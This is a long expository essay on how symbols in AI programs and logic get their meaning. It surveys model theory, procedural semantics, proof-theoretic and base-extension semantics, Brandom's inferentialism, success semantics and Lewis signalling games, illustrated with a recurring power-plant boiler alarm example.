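### The boiler without a name

Universal claims are a harder test. Suppose the program's language has only one name, b, and one predicate, H. The only premise is Hb, and the proposed conclusion is ∀xHx, "everything is H". Every stream in this vocabulary that contains Hb makes ∀xHx true, because b is the only term. So ∀xHx would follow from Hb. This is wrong if the plant has a second, cold boiler that has no name in the program.

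Adding more names does not solve the problem. If a language had infinitely many names, b1, b2, b3 and so on, and the premises were Hb1, Hb2, Hb3 and so on, then ∀xHx would follow from all the premises together but not from any finite number of them, so no finite proof could establish it. In Tarski's sense, ∀xHx does not follow even from all of them, because some things may have no name.

Kowalski's method avoids the mistake by introducing a new name when it denies the conclusion. The denial of ∀xHx is "something is not H". Kowalski uses clausal form, a notation that cannot express "something" directly, so one has to introduce a new constant, called a Skolem constant, and write ¬Hc. The language now has two names, b and c. A stream that contains Hb but not Hc makes both Hb and ¬Hc true, so ∀xHx does not follow from Hb.

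A standard theorem of logic generalises this result. A set of sentences in clausal form has a model if and only if it has a Herbrand model. (If the language includes "=", one must first add axioms for it.) The same first-order inferences are therefore valid under Kowalski's definition and Tarski's, provided the test can introduce new names. Allowing the inputs to introduce names would have the same effect, and a realistic agent needs such inputs anyway, as `smoke1` shows.

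This brings models back in a mathematical sense. A complete stream is an interpretation, and adding c to the language allows for things the language has not yet named. Kowalski accepts that one can understand his definition "pseudo-model-theoretically". But the members of these models are terms, as in Henkin's proof of completeness, so no symbol has to stand for anything outside the language. Logicists therefore cannot argue that because an inference is valid, its terms must refer to things in the world.

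This result does little to weaken the logicists' position, however. McDermott's defence of denotation concerned whether a premise is true, and a definition of consequence does not settle that. The agreement also does not extend beyond first-order logic. In second-order logic, which can also generalise about sets of things, the usual axioms for the real numbers are true only in structures with more members than any list of names could cover. No stream in a language whose names can be listed could make these axioms true, so on Kowalski's definition every sentence would follow from them.

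### Beliefs that have no model

Birnbaum raised a different objection to model theory, about contradictions. Nilsson had identified what a machine knows with the intended model of its sentences. If one of those sentences contradicts another, the set has no model, and the machine seems to know nothing. Every sentence also follows from a contradiction, so the machine would be entitled to conclude anything.

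Birnbaum thought that real agents nearly always have some inconsistent beliefs, because perception and learning are fallible. To correct a mistaken belief, an agent needs to notice that it conflicts with a true one. Yet in model theory, a large knowledge base with a single inconsistency is, in his words, "as meaningless and incoherent as gibberish". He wanted an account in which coherence comes in degrees.

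Under Hayes's test, a token means a concept if it denotes an instance of that concept in every model of the theory. If a theory has no models, any claim about all of its models is trivially true. So H would mean "too hot", but also "even number" and every other concept, which is an even odder result than Birnbaum claimed.

Birnbaum heard the logicist reply from McCarthy at a workshop. It treats every belief like Nilsson's rule about ripe apples, as applying only to things that are not abnormal. The beliefs then no longer contradict one another, and circumscription, which keeps abnormal things to a minimum, selects among their models.

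Birnbaum called this a desperate stratagem, because the designer can no longer tell what the beliefs mean. In an example he cited from Hanks and McDermott, Fred is born, someone loads a gun, and someone shoots Fred with it. Anyone shot with a loaded gun dies. One would expect to conclude that Fred is dead, but circumscription also permits models in which the gun becomes unloaded before the shot and Fred survives. If three or four beliefs can have such unexpected models, nobody could foresee the models of a large knowledge base. The example shows that consistency alone is of little use, though a better way of selecting models might exclude the unwanted ones.

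Another, simpler reply is that an interpretation assigns referents to symbols even if it is not a model of the sentences. If the program at the power plant contains both "Hb" and "not Hb", no interpretation makes both true. But H still denotes the boilers that are too hot, and b still denotes boiler 2, so exactly one of the two sentences is false, and an engineer can find out which by looking at the boiler. Birnbaum's argument is therefore strong against Hayes and Nilsson, who derive meaning or knowledge from the models of a whole theory, but weak against McDermott's early practice of stating truth conditions for each kind of expression.

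Replacing models with streams would not have helped Birnbaum either. If the premises are inconsistent, no stream makes them all true, so everything follows from them on Kowalski's definition too. The way Kowalski's agent searches protects it, because an agent that reasons only from its latest input or current question may never use a contradiction in an unrelated part of its memory. A logicist's program could search the same way.

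### Meaning as causal role

Birnbaum's alternative is a *functional semantics*, in which a representation gets its meaning from its causal role in an agent's mental processes and ultimately in perception and action. A term's meaning depends on the inferences the agent actually makes with it, not all those it could make in principle. "Prime number" therefore means something different to Birnbaum than to a number theorist, and its meaning for him would change if he studied the subject.

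This theory applies as easily to inconsistent beliefs as to consistent ones, since both have causes and effects. It also includes action, which knowledge assimilation leaves out. At the power plant, the causal role of "Hb" runs from the sensor through "Ab" to the bell. Birnbaum admitted that on this view nobody can specify what an agent knows independently of what it does, but he thought that was correct. He cited QA3, an early program by Cordell Green that solved problems by proving theorems. Whether it could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or write a sorting program depended critically on how Green formulated the axioms, even when the formulations were logically equivalent. This is good evidence that form affects performance but weaker evidence about meaning, because two sets of axioms can describe the same puzzle even if one is easier for a program to use.

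A difficulty is that people who draw different inferences would mean different things by the same word, and everyone draws slightly different inferences. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2002) defends a related theory of how computers can think. He answers this difficulty by saying that people can negotiate their meanings until they understand each other well enough.

Mistakes are harder to explain if a symbol's meaning is its causal role. The maintenance engineer added the rule that every boiler due for inspection is H. Her rule gives H a new causal role, since the program now sounds the alarm for cold boilers as well. On this view, she has changed what H means rather than made a false statement about it. Calling the rule a mistake requires a standard that does not change whenever the program does. The intended denotation of H is one such standard, and the plant's purpose in installing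 the alarm is another.

Birnbaum did not claim to have a finished theory. He compared attempts to define "knowledge" and "belief" in his day with biologists' attempts to define "life" a century earlier. The philosopher Ned Block (1986) defended a similar view in more detail. The first item on his list of what a theory of meaning should do was to explain how meaning relates to reference and truth. For Block, then, an explanation of reference starts with a causal role. If the role of "Hb" connects it, through the sensor, to the heat of boiler 2, that role is at least a plausible candidate for what makes "Hb" a sentence about boiler 2.

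### Meanings as procedures

*Procedural semantics*, a more specific theory of this kind, holds that the meaning of a word is a procedure for using it, such as a test for whether something is red. In *What's in a Link*, William Woods (1975) argued for it by pointing out that logicians say how the truth of "snow is white and Socrates is mortal" depends on the truth of its two parts, but generally do not specify the conditions under which snow is white. Woods thought that anyone who understands a sentence must have stored some effective way of deciding whether it is true in a given situation. He proposed specifying this as a procedure that takes a sentence and a possible state of the world and returns "true" or "false".

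For Hb, such a procedure might find the sensor on boiler 2, read it, and return "true" if the reading is above the limit. Woods called this picture a gross oversimplification. The best procedures one can hope for give no answer in some cases, and others need historical data that is no longer available. A program cannot now test "boiler 2 was too hot on the day the plant opened", so it would have to infer what the test would have shown. Woods wanted to keep the philosophers' truth conditions and complete them with procedures, which real machines carry out and which are "thereby anchored to physics".

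Woods used the idea in several programs that answered questions. Winograd (1973) described a program that carried out commands and answered questions in English. He represented much of its knowledge as procedures, and considered this one of his most useful principles. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to people, by analogy with how computers process programming languages. A listener first *compiles* a sentence, translating it into an internal program, and may then execute the program. This explains how someone can understand "close the door" without closing it.

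In *Procedural semantics*, a paper for a 1979 symposium, the philosopher Patrick Suppes notes that a computable function can usually be computed by an unlimited number of procedures. For example, one can test whether a number is even by looking at its last digit or by dividing it by two. Two people who use these different tests never disagree about which numbers are even. The natural explanation of why they mean the same by "even" seems to be that both tests detect the same property, but this relies on what the word denotes. A proceduralist could instead answer that people who know both tests treat any disagreement between the tests as a sign of an error in one, and that this practice ties the tests to one word.

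### More symbols

The best-known attack on procedural semantics is Jerry Fodor's *Tom Swift and his procedural grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes its target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor objects that compiling a sentence only produces more symbols. Machine code needs an interpretation as much as the English sentence did, so the translation does not explain what either is about. Although Winograd had written one of the most successful procedural programs, he credited Fodor when separating the operational question from the question of meaning.

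The objection works well against compiling alone, but it is less clear that it works against executing. If the procedure for Hb looks up an entry in a table, it ends with another symbol, and one can ask what that symbol stands for. But if the procedure reads a sensor, it ends with a physical event caused by the boiler's heat, which is the kind of anchor Woods had in mind. A supporter of Fodor can still say that physics alone does not determine what the procedure tests for. The same voltage indicates both a hot boiler and a warm wire, and the procedure runs identically whichever of these "Hb" is about.

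Fodor's own theory also relies on such connections. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that the concepts expressed by single words get their content from "informational" relations to things in the environment. So he and Woods agree that something must link symbols to the world and that translation does not. They disagree about whether the rest of what a system does with a symbol contributes to its meaning. Fodor thought it does not, because he considered single-word concepts "atoms" without internal structure.

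The AI researcher Yorick Wilks took the other side in *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*. He refused a limited concession that Fodor and Ernest Lepore had offered AI researchers, because he considered a semantics based on a symbol's role in inference "a perfectly reasonable doctrine in its own right". Johnson-Laird eventually moved closer to Fodor's demand by adopting an account in which meaning depends partly on the world outside the mind. In *Mental models and meaning*, Fowler concludes that this change removed the old objections to Johnson-Laird's theory but that the new account is inconsistent for other reasons.

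Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, argued that the two sides were describing different relations and that a complete theory needs both. For any internal expression s, he wrote Φ(s) for what it designates and Ψ(s) for what the machine turns it into. In logic, Ψ corresponds to derivability, and soundness is a statement about how Ψ relates to Φ. The two relations differ for an expression in the programming language LISP that sets A to 2 and adds 1 to the result. The expression designates the number three, while the machine returns the numeral "3" and leaves A with the value 2. A theory has to mention the machine's operations to account for the change to A, and the number to explain why "3" is the right answer.

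Smith also found that LISP's standard rule for evaluating expressions does not consistently separate the two relations. In some cases it returns a simpler expression for the same thing, so that Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s). In others it returns the thing itself, so that Ψ(s) = Φ(s). Stating this criticism requires describing Φ separately from Ψ, which is a good reason for designers to keep denotation. But Smith thought people attribute Φ to computers. In his view, a calculator is a computer because we take parts of it to stand for numbers, which we don't do with a car. Engineers need this attribution to understand the machine, which is close to McDermott's position in 1978. But that need does not show that the calculator's symbols would refer to anything if nobody interpreted them.

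### Robots without a knowledge base

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT from layers of simple controllers, each connecting sensors to motors, with no central knowledge base. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks took this as evidence that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world. His robots show that perception and action can produce outcomes without symbols, but not that symbols can produce outcomes without referring to anything. The power plant could likewise replace its program with a thermostat on each boiler, wired directly to the bell. That plant wouldn't need "Hb", but this is no evidence about what "Hb" refers to in a plant that uses it.

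## The case that inference rules give symbols their meaning

Inferentialists hold that an expression's meaning is its role in inference. Most of them mean the inferences people ought to make with it, whatever a person or program actually does. This lets them call it a mistake when the maintenance engineer made the alarm sound for cold boilers, whereas if the meaning of H is its causal role, she changed what H means. Inferentialism is easiest to state for logical words, because Gerhard Gentzen wrote down a full set of rules for them in the 1930s.

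### Rules as definitions

Gentzen's system of *natural deduction* has two kinds of rules for each logical word. An introduction rule specifies when one may derive a sentence built with the word, and an elimination rule specifies what one may derive from such a sentence.

- "And" introduction: from A and B, derive A ∧ B.
- "And" elimination: from A ∧ B, derive A, or derive B.
- "If" introduction: assume A, and derive B with its help. Then derive A → B, which no longer depends on the assumption.
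- "If" elimination: from A → B and A, derive B.

Gentzen wrote that the introduction rules are "as it were, the 'definitions' of the symbols concerned" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*). He thought the elimination rules were consequences of these definitions. Stafford's *Prawitz's Conjecture is False; So What?* (2023) explains that the introduction rule for "if" treats A → B as a method for getting from A to B, and the elimination rule uses that method.

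None of the four rules mentions truth or anything that A and B might stand for. On Tarski's approach, the rules for "and" are correct because they never lead from truths to a falsehood. An inferentialist thinks the rules need no such justification, and that anyone who has mastered them already knows what "and" means.

### Tonk

In a short paper of 1960, *The Runabout Inference-Ticket*, the logician Arthur Prior invented a word to show that this cannot be right. The word is "tonk", and it has these rules:

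- Introduction: from A, derive A tonk B.
- Elimination: from A tonk B, derive B.

Now take any true sentence about the power plant:

1. Boiler 2 is cold. (premise)
2. Boiler 2 is cold tonk boiler 5 is on fire. (from line 1, by introduction)
3. Boiler 5 is on fire. (from line 2, by elimination)

With tonk in the language, one can derive every sentence from every other. If rules were enough to give a word a meaning, tonk would have one. Prior concluded that a word must have a meaning first, and that this meaning determines which inferences with it are valid.

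According to model theory, the fault in tonk is that no truth condition fits both of its rules. Suppose A is true and B is false. The introduction rule, from A to A tonk B, preserves truth only if A tonk B is true, but the elimination rule, from A tonk B to B, preserves truth only if A tonk B is false. An inferentialist has to find the fault without appealing to truth.

Nuel Belnap replied in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that we always define a new word within a language where some sentences can already be derived from others. The rules for the new word should be *conservative*, meaning that they create no new derivations between sentences that lack the word. The rules for "and" pass this test, but the rules for "tonk" fail it because they allow line 3 to be derived from line 1, and neither line contains "tonk".

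The result of the test depends on what was already in the language. On their own, Gentzen's rules for "if" do not yield Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, although it is true in every interpretation in the usual sense. The classical rule for "not" lets one derive A if the assumption "not A" leads to a contradiction. Adding "not" with this rule makes Peirce's law derivable, even though the law does not contain "not". Either the ordinary "not" of mathematics is defective in the same way as tonk, or Gentzen's rules did not completely define "if".

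### Removing a detour

Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz instead compared a word's introduction rule with its elimination rule. The two are in *harmony*, Dummett's term, if the elimination rule yields no more than the introduction rule required. One can test this by applying the introduction rule, then immediately the elimination rule, and checking whether the result could have been proved without these two steps. In the example below, Pb means "the pressure in boiler 2 is dangerous".

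| With the detour | Without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Assume Hb | 1. Hb, from the sensor |
| 2. Pb, from line 1 | 2. Pb, from line 1 |
| 3. Ab, from line 2 | 3. Ab, from line 2 |
| 4. Hb → Ab, by "if" introduction | |
| 5. Hb, from the sensor | |
| 6. Ab, from lines 4 and 5, by "if" elimination | |

The shorter derivation uses the sensor's report in place of the longer one's assumption. Everything needed to derive Ab was already available before "if" was introduced. Tonk allows no such shortening. Deleting the two tonk steps from the derivation about boiler 5 leaves only "boiler 2 is cold".

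Prawitz proved in 1965 that one can remove every detour from any derivation in *intuitionistic* logic, which does not assume the general law "A or not A". Any intuitionistic derivation from no assumptions therefore reduces to one that ends with an introduction. Classical logic lacks this property because the introduction rules for "or" require a derivation of one side, and classical logicians assert "A or not A" even when they can derive neither.

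Requiring harmony therefore conflicts with a common assumption. Nobody can now find out whether boiler 2 was too hot on the day the plant opened, but most people would still say that either it was or it wasn't. Dummett thought that nothing in our use of language entitles us to assume this. Classical logic does satisfy a version of harmony if derivations may have several conclusions at once, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people do not normally reason that way.

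### Prawitz's conjecture

Harmony is a test for pairs of rules. In the early 1970s, Prawitz went on to define validity for whole arguments, in competition with Tarski's definition of consequence. An argument here is any series of steps from assumptions to a conclusion, good or bad. Its validity is relative to a *base*, a set of rules for atomic sentences, such as "from Hb, derive Ab". Schroeder-Heister (2024), in *Prawitz's completeness conjecture*, gives a version of the definition that, leaving out contradictions, comes to this for a base S:

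- A derivation that uses only the rules in S, without assumptions, is valid in S.
- An argument without assumptions that ends with an introduction step is valid in S if the arguments for its premises are.
- Any other argument without assumptions is valid in S if it reduces, for instance by the removal of detours, to one of the first two kinds.
- An argument with assumptions is valid in S if it becomes valid whenever one replaces the assumptions with valid arguments for them. This must hold in S and in every base that extends S with further rules.

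An argument is logically valid if it is valid in every base. Without the clause about extensions, any conclusion would follow from Hb in a base with no way to derive Hb.

Prawitz conjectured in 1973 that intuitionistic logic is complete for this notion, meaning that its rules can reproduce every valid argument. He later called this obvious, and Dummett found it "exceedingly plausible". Piecha, de Campos Sanz and Schroeder-Heister showed that the conjecture is false even for "and", "or", "if" and "not". Their counterexample involves negation, but Stafford works through a simpler case. Let p, q and r be atomic, and suppose that p → (q ∨ r) is valid in S.

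1. Add p to S as an axiom. The larger base now has a valid argument for q ∨ r.
2. That argument reduces to one that ends with "or" introduction, so q or r must be derivable in the larger base. Say it is q.
3. Then p → q is valid in S, and so is (p → q) ∨ (p → r).

Intuitionistic logic does not permit this inference. An engineer may know that if the alarm is false, the sensor or the wiring is faulty, but be unable to establish either "if the alarm is false, the sensor is faulty" or "if the alarm is false, the wiring is faulty".

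The problem affects more than one definition. *Incompleteness of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic with Respect to Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (Piecha and Schroeder-Heister, 2019) proves incompleteness both for definitions that consider extensions of a base and for those that do not. The exception it discusses, a proposal by Warren Goldfarb, departs from the standard approach.

Stafford blames the treatment of atomic sentences. Step 1 assumes we may add p on its own. Suppose only three bases are allowed: the empty one, one with the axiom p and the rule "from p, derive q", and one with the axiom p and the rule "from p, derive r". The empty base then validates p → (q ∨ r) but neither p → q nor p → r, which is exactly the engineer's situation. Stafford and Schroeder-Heister both propose counting something as logically valid only if it holds for every choice of allowed bases, and intuitionistic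 logic is complete in that sense. This repair is reasonable, because no single model picks out the truths of classical logic either.

### Sandqvist's "or"

Tor Sandqvist kept all the bases and changed the definition of "or". His *base-extension semantics* applies to sentences directly. A base supports an atomic sentence if the sentence is derivable in that base, A ∧ B if it supports both parts, and A → B if every extension that supports A also supports B. It supports A ∨ B if, in every extension, any atomic sentence that follows from A and also from B is derivable.

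A base can support "the sensor or the wiring is faulty" even when neither half is derivable in it. According to *Support is Search* (2026), Sandqvist's theorem is that a sentence has support in every base if and only if it is intuitionistically provable. *Continuations and Completeness in Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) describes Sandqvist's proof of completeness, which assigns an atomic sentence to each complex one and builds a special base whose rules imitate natural deduction on these substitutes. If every base supports a sentence, this one does too, and its imitation of natural deduction yields a proof of the sentence.

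But the new clause for "or" resembles Gentzen's elimination rule rather than his introduction rules. So Sandqvist's theorem supports the idea that rules give logical words their meaning more strongly than it supports Gentzen's idea that the introduction rules do this alone.

Logicians have since extended the method quickly. Gheorghiu and Pym (2025), in *Base-extension Semantics for Intuitionistic Predicate Logic*, added "all" and "some". Their bases may contain rules that require a premise for a fresh name, which appears in neither the assumptions nor the base. Such names serve much the same purpose as the new constants that let Kowalski's method account for the unnamed boiler. For second-order logic, they obtain the weaker system that Henkin studied rather than the full one. *Base-extension Semantics for Intuitionistic Modal Logics* (2025) covers words for necessity and possibility. Piccolomini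 d'Aragona (2025), in *A comparison of three kinds of monotonic proof-theoretic semantics*, established conditions for passing between Prawitz's approach and two versions of base semantics.

### Model theory under another name?

Base-extension semantics looks much like model theory, since both define validity by going through every structure of some kind. Piecha and Schroeder-Heister note that classical model theory satisfies the five general conditions they place on a proof-theoretic semantics. Base-extension semantics is most like Kripke models, which represent states of information that grow over time. In these models, A → B holds at a state if B holds at every later state where A does. A larger base corresponds to a later state. For classical linear logic, in which premises are resources that one can use up, *From Phase Semantics to Base-extension Semantics (and back)* (2026) proves that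 base-extension semantics is equivalent to an existing model-theoretic semantics, with translations in both directions.

*Connecting Base-Extension Semantics, Beth Semantics, and Ecumenical Logic* (2026) argues that the similarity with Kripke models weakens beyond words like "and". For example, no state in a Kripke model contains a contradiction, so "not p" holds wherever p never becomes true later. But one can always extend a base by adding p as an axiom, so if no base could support a contradiction, no base could support "not p" for any atomic p, as Schroeder-Heister points out. He therefore lets a base support a contradiction when every atomic sentence is derivable in it.

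The rules in a base also matter apart from the atomic sentences they produce. An empty base and a base whose only rule is "from Hb, derive Ab" both derive no atomic sentences, but only the second supports Hb → Ab. By contrast, two classical interpretations that make the same atomic sentences true must also agree on whether Hb → Ab is true.

A base contains rules and no referents, and that matters more than whether this approach deserves the name "model theory". *Bilateral base-extension semantics* (2025) argues that logical validity ultimately reduces to derivability in all bases. One can therefore define which inferences are valid without assigning anything to H, as with Kowalski's streams. But this definition covers every base, including one with the mistaken rule about boilers due for inspection. Someone still has to choose the right base for the plant, just as someone has to choose the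 intended interpretation.

### From "and" to "fire"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that many good inferences depend on the content of ordinary words. People go straight from "there's smoke" to "there's fire", and for Sellars this inference is part of what the words mean. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he also described moves that are not inferences. In a *language-entry* move, a speaker responds to something in the world with a sentence, as when she sees flames and says "fire". She has learned this response and does not derive it from an earlier sentence about her eyes. In a *language-exit* move, she responds to a sentence with an action, as when she decides to put out the fire and reaches for the extinguisher.

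Robert Brandom, who coined the word "inferentialism", developed this into a general theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He accepts that "red" needs entry moves, from seeing something to saying something, but denies that these are enough. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person says it. The parrot still does not mean that the thing is red, because it cannot conclude that the thing has a colour, or take the claim back on hearing that the thing is green. Brandom calls the view that inferences between sentences are enough by themselves "hyperinferentialism", and thinks it plausible at most for logical words.

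For Brandom, speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. An engineer who asserts "boiler 2 is too hot" takes on a *commitment*, and her colleagues may ask what *entitlement* she has to it, which a sensor reading might provide. The sentence gets its meaning from how it changes the score. It commits her to "boiler 2 isn't cold", and it may entitle her to "someone left a valve shut" until she learns otherwise. Because entitlements can be lost, this account also fits the guess about the empty soda cup, which was a problem for the view that all reasoning is deduction.

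Conservativeness is a poor test for words of this kind. Dummett's example was "Boche", an old slur. People applied it to anyone German and inferred from it that the person was cruel, so the word allowed an inference from nationality to cruelty. Brandom replied that good scientific words also allow new inferences. "Temperature", for example, lets us use the height of a column of mercury to make a prediction about ice. The slur is faulty because the inference it adds is bad.

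The same goes for the maintenance engineer's rule, which lets her infer "requires an alarm" from "due for inspection". Her colleagues should reject it because a cold boiler that is due for inspection doesn't require an alarm. That is a judgement about boilers, and they couldn't reach it just by checking whether the rules fit one another.

### Reporting what someone is talking about

Critics object that none of this makes a word refer to anything. The inference from H to A works as well for multiples of four as for boilers. Entry and exit moves rule out the numerical reading, but they don't settle whether H is about hot boilers or warm wires.

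Brandom's answer begins with the way people report one another's claims. Suppose Ann says, "The boiler by the pump is too hot." She thinks that this is boiler 3, but Ben knows that it is boiler 2. He can report her in two ways:

- "Ann claims that the boiler by the pump is too hot."
- "Ann claims of boiler 2 that it is too hot."

In the first report, Ben keeps to Ann's description. In the second, he attributes the claim to her but takes responsibility himself for saying which boiler it concerns. Ann would reject the second report, but it is the one Ben can act on. Brandom holds that people use "of" and "about" to make reports of the second kind, and that Ben treats Ann's words as referring to boiler 2 by being prepared to make such a report. In his view, the word "refers" helps to build long pronouns rather than naming a relation between words and things. One such pronoun is "the thing Ann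 referred to as 'the boiler by the pump'", which depends on Ann's phrase much as "it" depends on an earlier noun.

This explains how people who draw different inferences from a word can still learn from each other, since each can restate the other's claims in terms she accepts. It also allows for error. If the sensor is broken, Ann may be fully entitled to her claim, while Ben, who has just touched the cold boiler, counts it as false.

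But the second report seems to work only because Ben's own words, "boiler 2", are about boiler 2. A third colleague could report Ben's claims, and we could then ask what makes her words about boiler 2. Brandom accepts that nobody can compare words with things without relying on such reports. He takes this to show that reference is nothing more than what the reports express. Someone who agrees with Field that denotation needs a physical explanation will think that Brandom has declined to give one.

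The difficulty is greatest when everyone is wrong, as when the whole staff trusts a faulty sensor. Brandom can say that "boiler 2 is too hot" and "we are all entitled to claim that boiler 2 is too hot" still differ in content, because they are incompatible with different claims. For example, "nobody has any evidence about boiler 2" is compatible with the first but not the second. So the staff can understand the suggestion that they are all mistaken. But this does not explain what makes them mistaken, and the obvious answer, that "boiler 2" refers to a boiler that is cold, relies on reference, which Brandom wanted to do without.

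Ben's exit move raises a similar question. He shuts down boiler 2 because of his report, and the boiler by the pump cools. If he had been wrong about which boiler was by the pump, his colleagues might still have treated him as entitled to shut down boiler 2, but the boiler by the pump would have stayed hot.

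## The case that successful action gives symbols their content

Ben's colleagues could approve of his shutting down boiler 2, but their approval could not cool the boiler by the pump. Whether an action works depends on the facts, and some philosophers use this to explain what beliefs and symbols are about. In their view, a belief's truth condition is roughly whatever must be true for actions based on it to succeed.

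In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey described a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. One can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour concerns poison because it is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, since avoiding harmless ones just loses the chicken a meal. More generally, one might call any set of actions a belief that p if the actions are useful if and only if p is true.

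The chicken needs no word for poison, and nobody has to interpret its behaviour. But Ramsey then set such beliefs aside to discuss those that people express in words. For those, he assumed that each name means an object and left this relation unanalysed. He thought logicians would gain as little from analysing it as chess players would from studying the atoms in their chessmen.

### Whyte's principle

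In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's idea to all beliefs, in a theory now known as *success semantics*. One can write his central principle, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*, as a formula. Let B be a belief, D a desire, and A(B, D) the action that B and D would cause together. The truth condition of B is the condition p such that

for every desire D, if p, then A(B, D) fulfils D.

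In Nanay's example, a woman wants some cookies, and this desire and a belief together make her open the cupboard. If the cookies are in the cupboard, she gets what she wants, so "the cookies are in the cupboard" is a good candidate for what she believes. "The cookies are in the cupboard and it is Tuesday" would also guarantee success, so what she believes has to be the least demanding condition that does.

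The words "for every desire" exclude many lucky successes. Suppose the woman wants something sweet, and the cupboard contains chocolate but no cookies. Her false belief that it contains cookies leads to a successful action. If this were the only desire that counted, her belief would be true whenever there was something sweet in the cupboard. But the same belief would also send her there if she had promised a guest cookies, and chocolate would not satisfy that desire.

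Because the formula relies on desires, Whyte also had to explain what determines the object of a desire. He started with basic desires. On his account, the object of such a desire is whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that achieved this, as eating cherries does for a desire to eat cherries. Convincing imitation cherries might do the same for someone who wants only real ones, so he added that the object must still have this effect however much the person's perception improved.

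### Other beliefs and locked doors

The woman also relies on her beliefs about where the cupboard is. If she wrongly thinks it is in the bathroom, she won't find the cookies even if they are in the cupboard. Simon Blackburn objected that no single fact can guarantee success, because an agent may have any amount of "rubbish in her head" that misdirects her.

The standard reply is to compare many actions. The belief about the cookies also guides the woman when she tells a guest where to look or hides the cupboard key from a child, and each time it works together with different beliefs. Nanay compares this to simultaneous equations. One cannot find x from x + y = 5 alone, but if x + z = 7 and y + z = 6, then x is 3, y is 2 and z is 4. The successes and failures of many actions might together fix the truth conditions of all the beliefs behind them in the same way. But some sets of equations have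 several solutions, and the permutation argument, which systematically swaps the referents of words without changing which sentences are true, is a reason to worry that the set derived from actions does too.

Even a person whose beliefs are all true can fail. Suppose that someone has locked the cupboard without telling the woman. Whyte replied that people also act on a belief that nothing will physically prevent them from succeeding, and that this belief is false here. Nanay argues that the reply fails on either of two ways of understanding this extra belief:

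- It might be a belief that people need before they will act. But the woman only needs to lack the belief that something is in the way, which is different from believing that nothing is. People also often try things that they expect may fail.
- It might be, by definition, whatever belief would guarantee success if it were true along with the others. Whyte's principle then holds by definition and explains nothing about the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard. Brandom, the inferentialist, had made a similar complaint.

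To solve these problems, Nanay himself returns to a claim as modest as Ramsey's. He applies the idea only to what he calls *pragmatic representations*, the mental states that immediately guide an action, such as a representation of how far away a cup is while one reaches for it. At the power plant, the string "Ab" comes closest to this role because it triggers the bell directly. It is much less clear that the idea extends to "Hb" or to the general rule that connects the two. In *Still Unsuccessful* (2018), González de Prado Salas considers the problems of success semantics unsolved.

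### A game without a shared language

Success semantics starts with agents who already have beliefs and desires. In 1969, David Lewis introduced a kind of game that requires much less. Suppose boiler 2 is equally likely to be hot or cold, and a sender can see which it is. A receiver in another room can open a cooling valve or leave it shut. The sender can show her a circle or a square, but neither shape means anything yet. Each player's payoff is 1 if the valve is open when the boiler is hot or shut when it is cold, and 0 otherwise.

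If both players choose at random, they succeed half the time, so their expected payoff is 1/2. Suppose instead that the sender shows a circle when the boiler is hot and a square when it is cold, and the receiver opens the valve only for the circle. Their expected payoff is then 1, and it stays 1 if both players swap the roles of the two shapes. According to *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), a game of this size has exactly these two *signalling systems*. The players can also settle on a worse arrangement, in which the sender always shows a circle and the receiver always leaves the valve shut. Their expected payoff is then 1/2, and neither can improve it by changing alone.

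Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, describe a simple way to learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state of the boiler, and each starts with one ball marked "circle" and one marked "square". The receiver has one urn for each shape, and each starts with one ball marked "open" and one marked "shut". The sender draws from the urn for the state she sees, and the receiver draws from the urn for the shape she is shown. Both then put their balls back. If they succeeded, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn she drew from.

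Suppose the boiler is hot in round 1, the sender draws "circle" and the receiver draws "open". In round 2, it is cold and they draw "square" and "shut". Both rounds are successes, and the urns change as follows:

| | Hot urn | Cold urn | Circle urn | Square urn | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 circle, 1 square | 1 circle, 1 square | 1 open, 1 shut | 1 open, 1 shut | 1/2 |
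| After round 1 | 2 circles, 1 square | 1 circle, 1 square | 2 open, 1 shut | 1 open, 1 shut | 37/72 (about 0.51) |
| After round 2 | 2 circles, 1 square | 1 circle, 2 squares | 2 open, 1 shut | 1 open, 2 shut | 5/9 (about 0.56) |

To check the last figure, suppose the boiler is hot in round 3. The players succeed using the circle with probability 2/3 × 2/3 and using the square with probability 1/3 × 1/3, for a total of 5/9. The calculation for a cold boiler is the same. After round 1, by contrast, the players had improved only for hot boilers. For cold ones, their chance of success had fallen to 5/12, because the receiver had become more likely to open the valve when she saw a circle.

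Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that with two states, two signals and two acts, this procedure leads to optimal coordination in the long run, even though the game has other equilibria. Because the urns start symmetrical, the circle is as likely to end up paired with the hot boiler as with the cold one.

Larger games can turn out worse. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff still rises on average and approaches a limit, but the limit may be less than 1. For example, suppose the boiler can be hot, cold or leaking, each state requires a different act, and the sender also has a triangle. The players may end up using both the circle and the square for "hot" and the triangle for both "cold" and "leaking". They always succeed when the boiler is hot. In the other two states, the receiver has to guess, and her chances of being right in each add up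 to 1, so they succeed two-thirds of the time overall. The theorem shows that such an outcome has a positive probability, but not how large that probability is.

### What the modeller supplies

In the small game, the circle acquires a use although nobody has decided what it should mean. The players only need to remember which choices succeeded, and they don't have to know that they are communicating. This is good evidence that symbols can come to guide successful action without any prior meaning.

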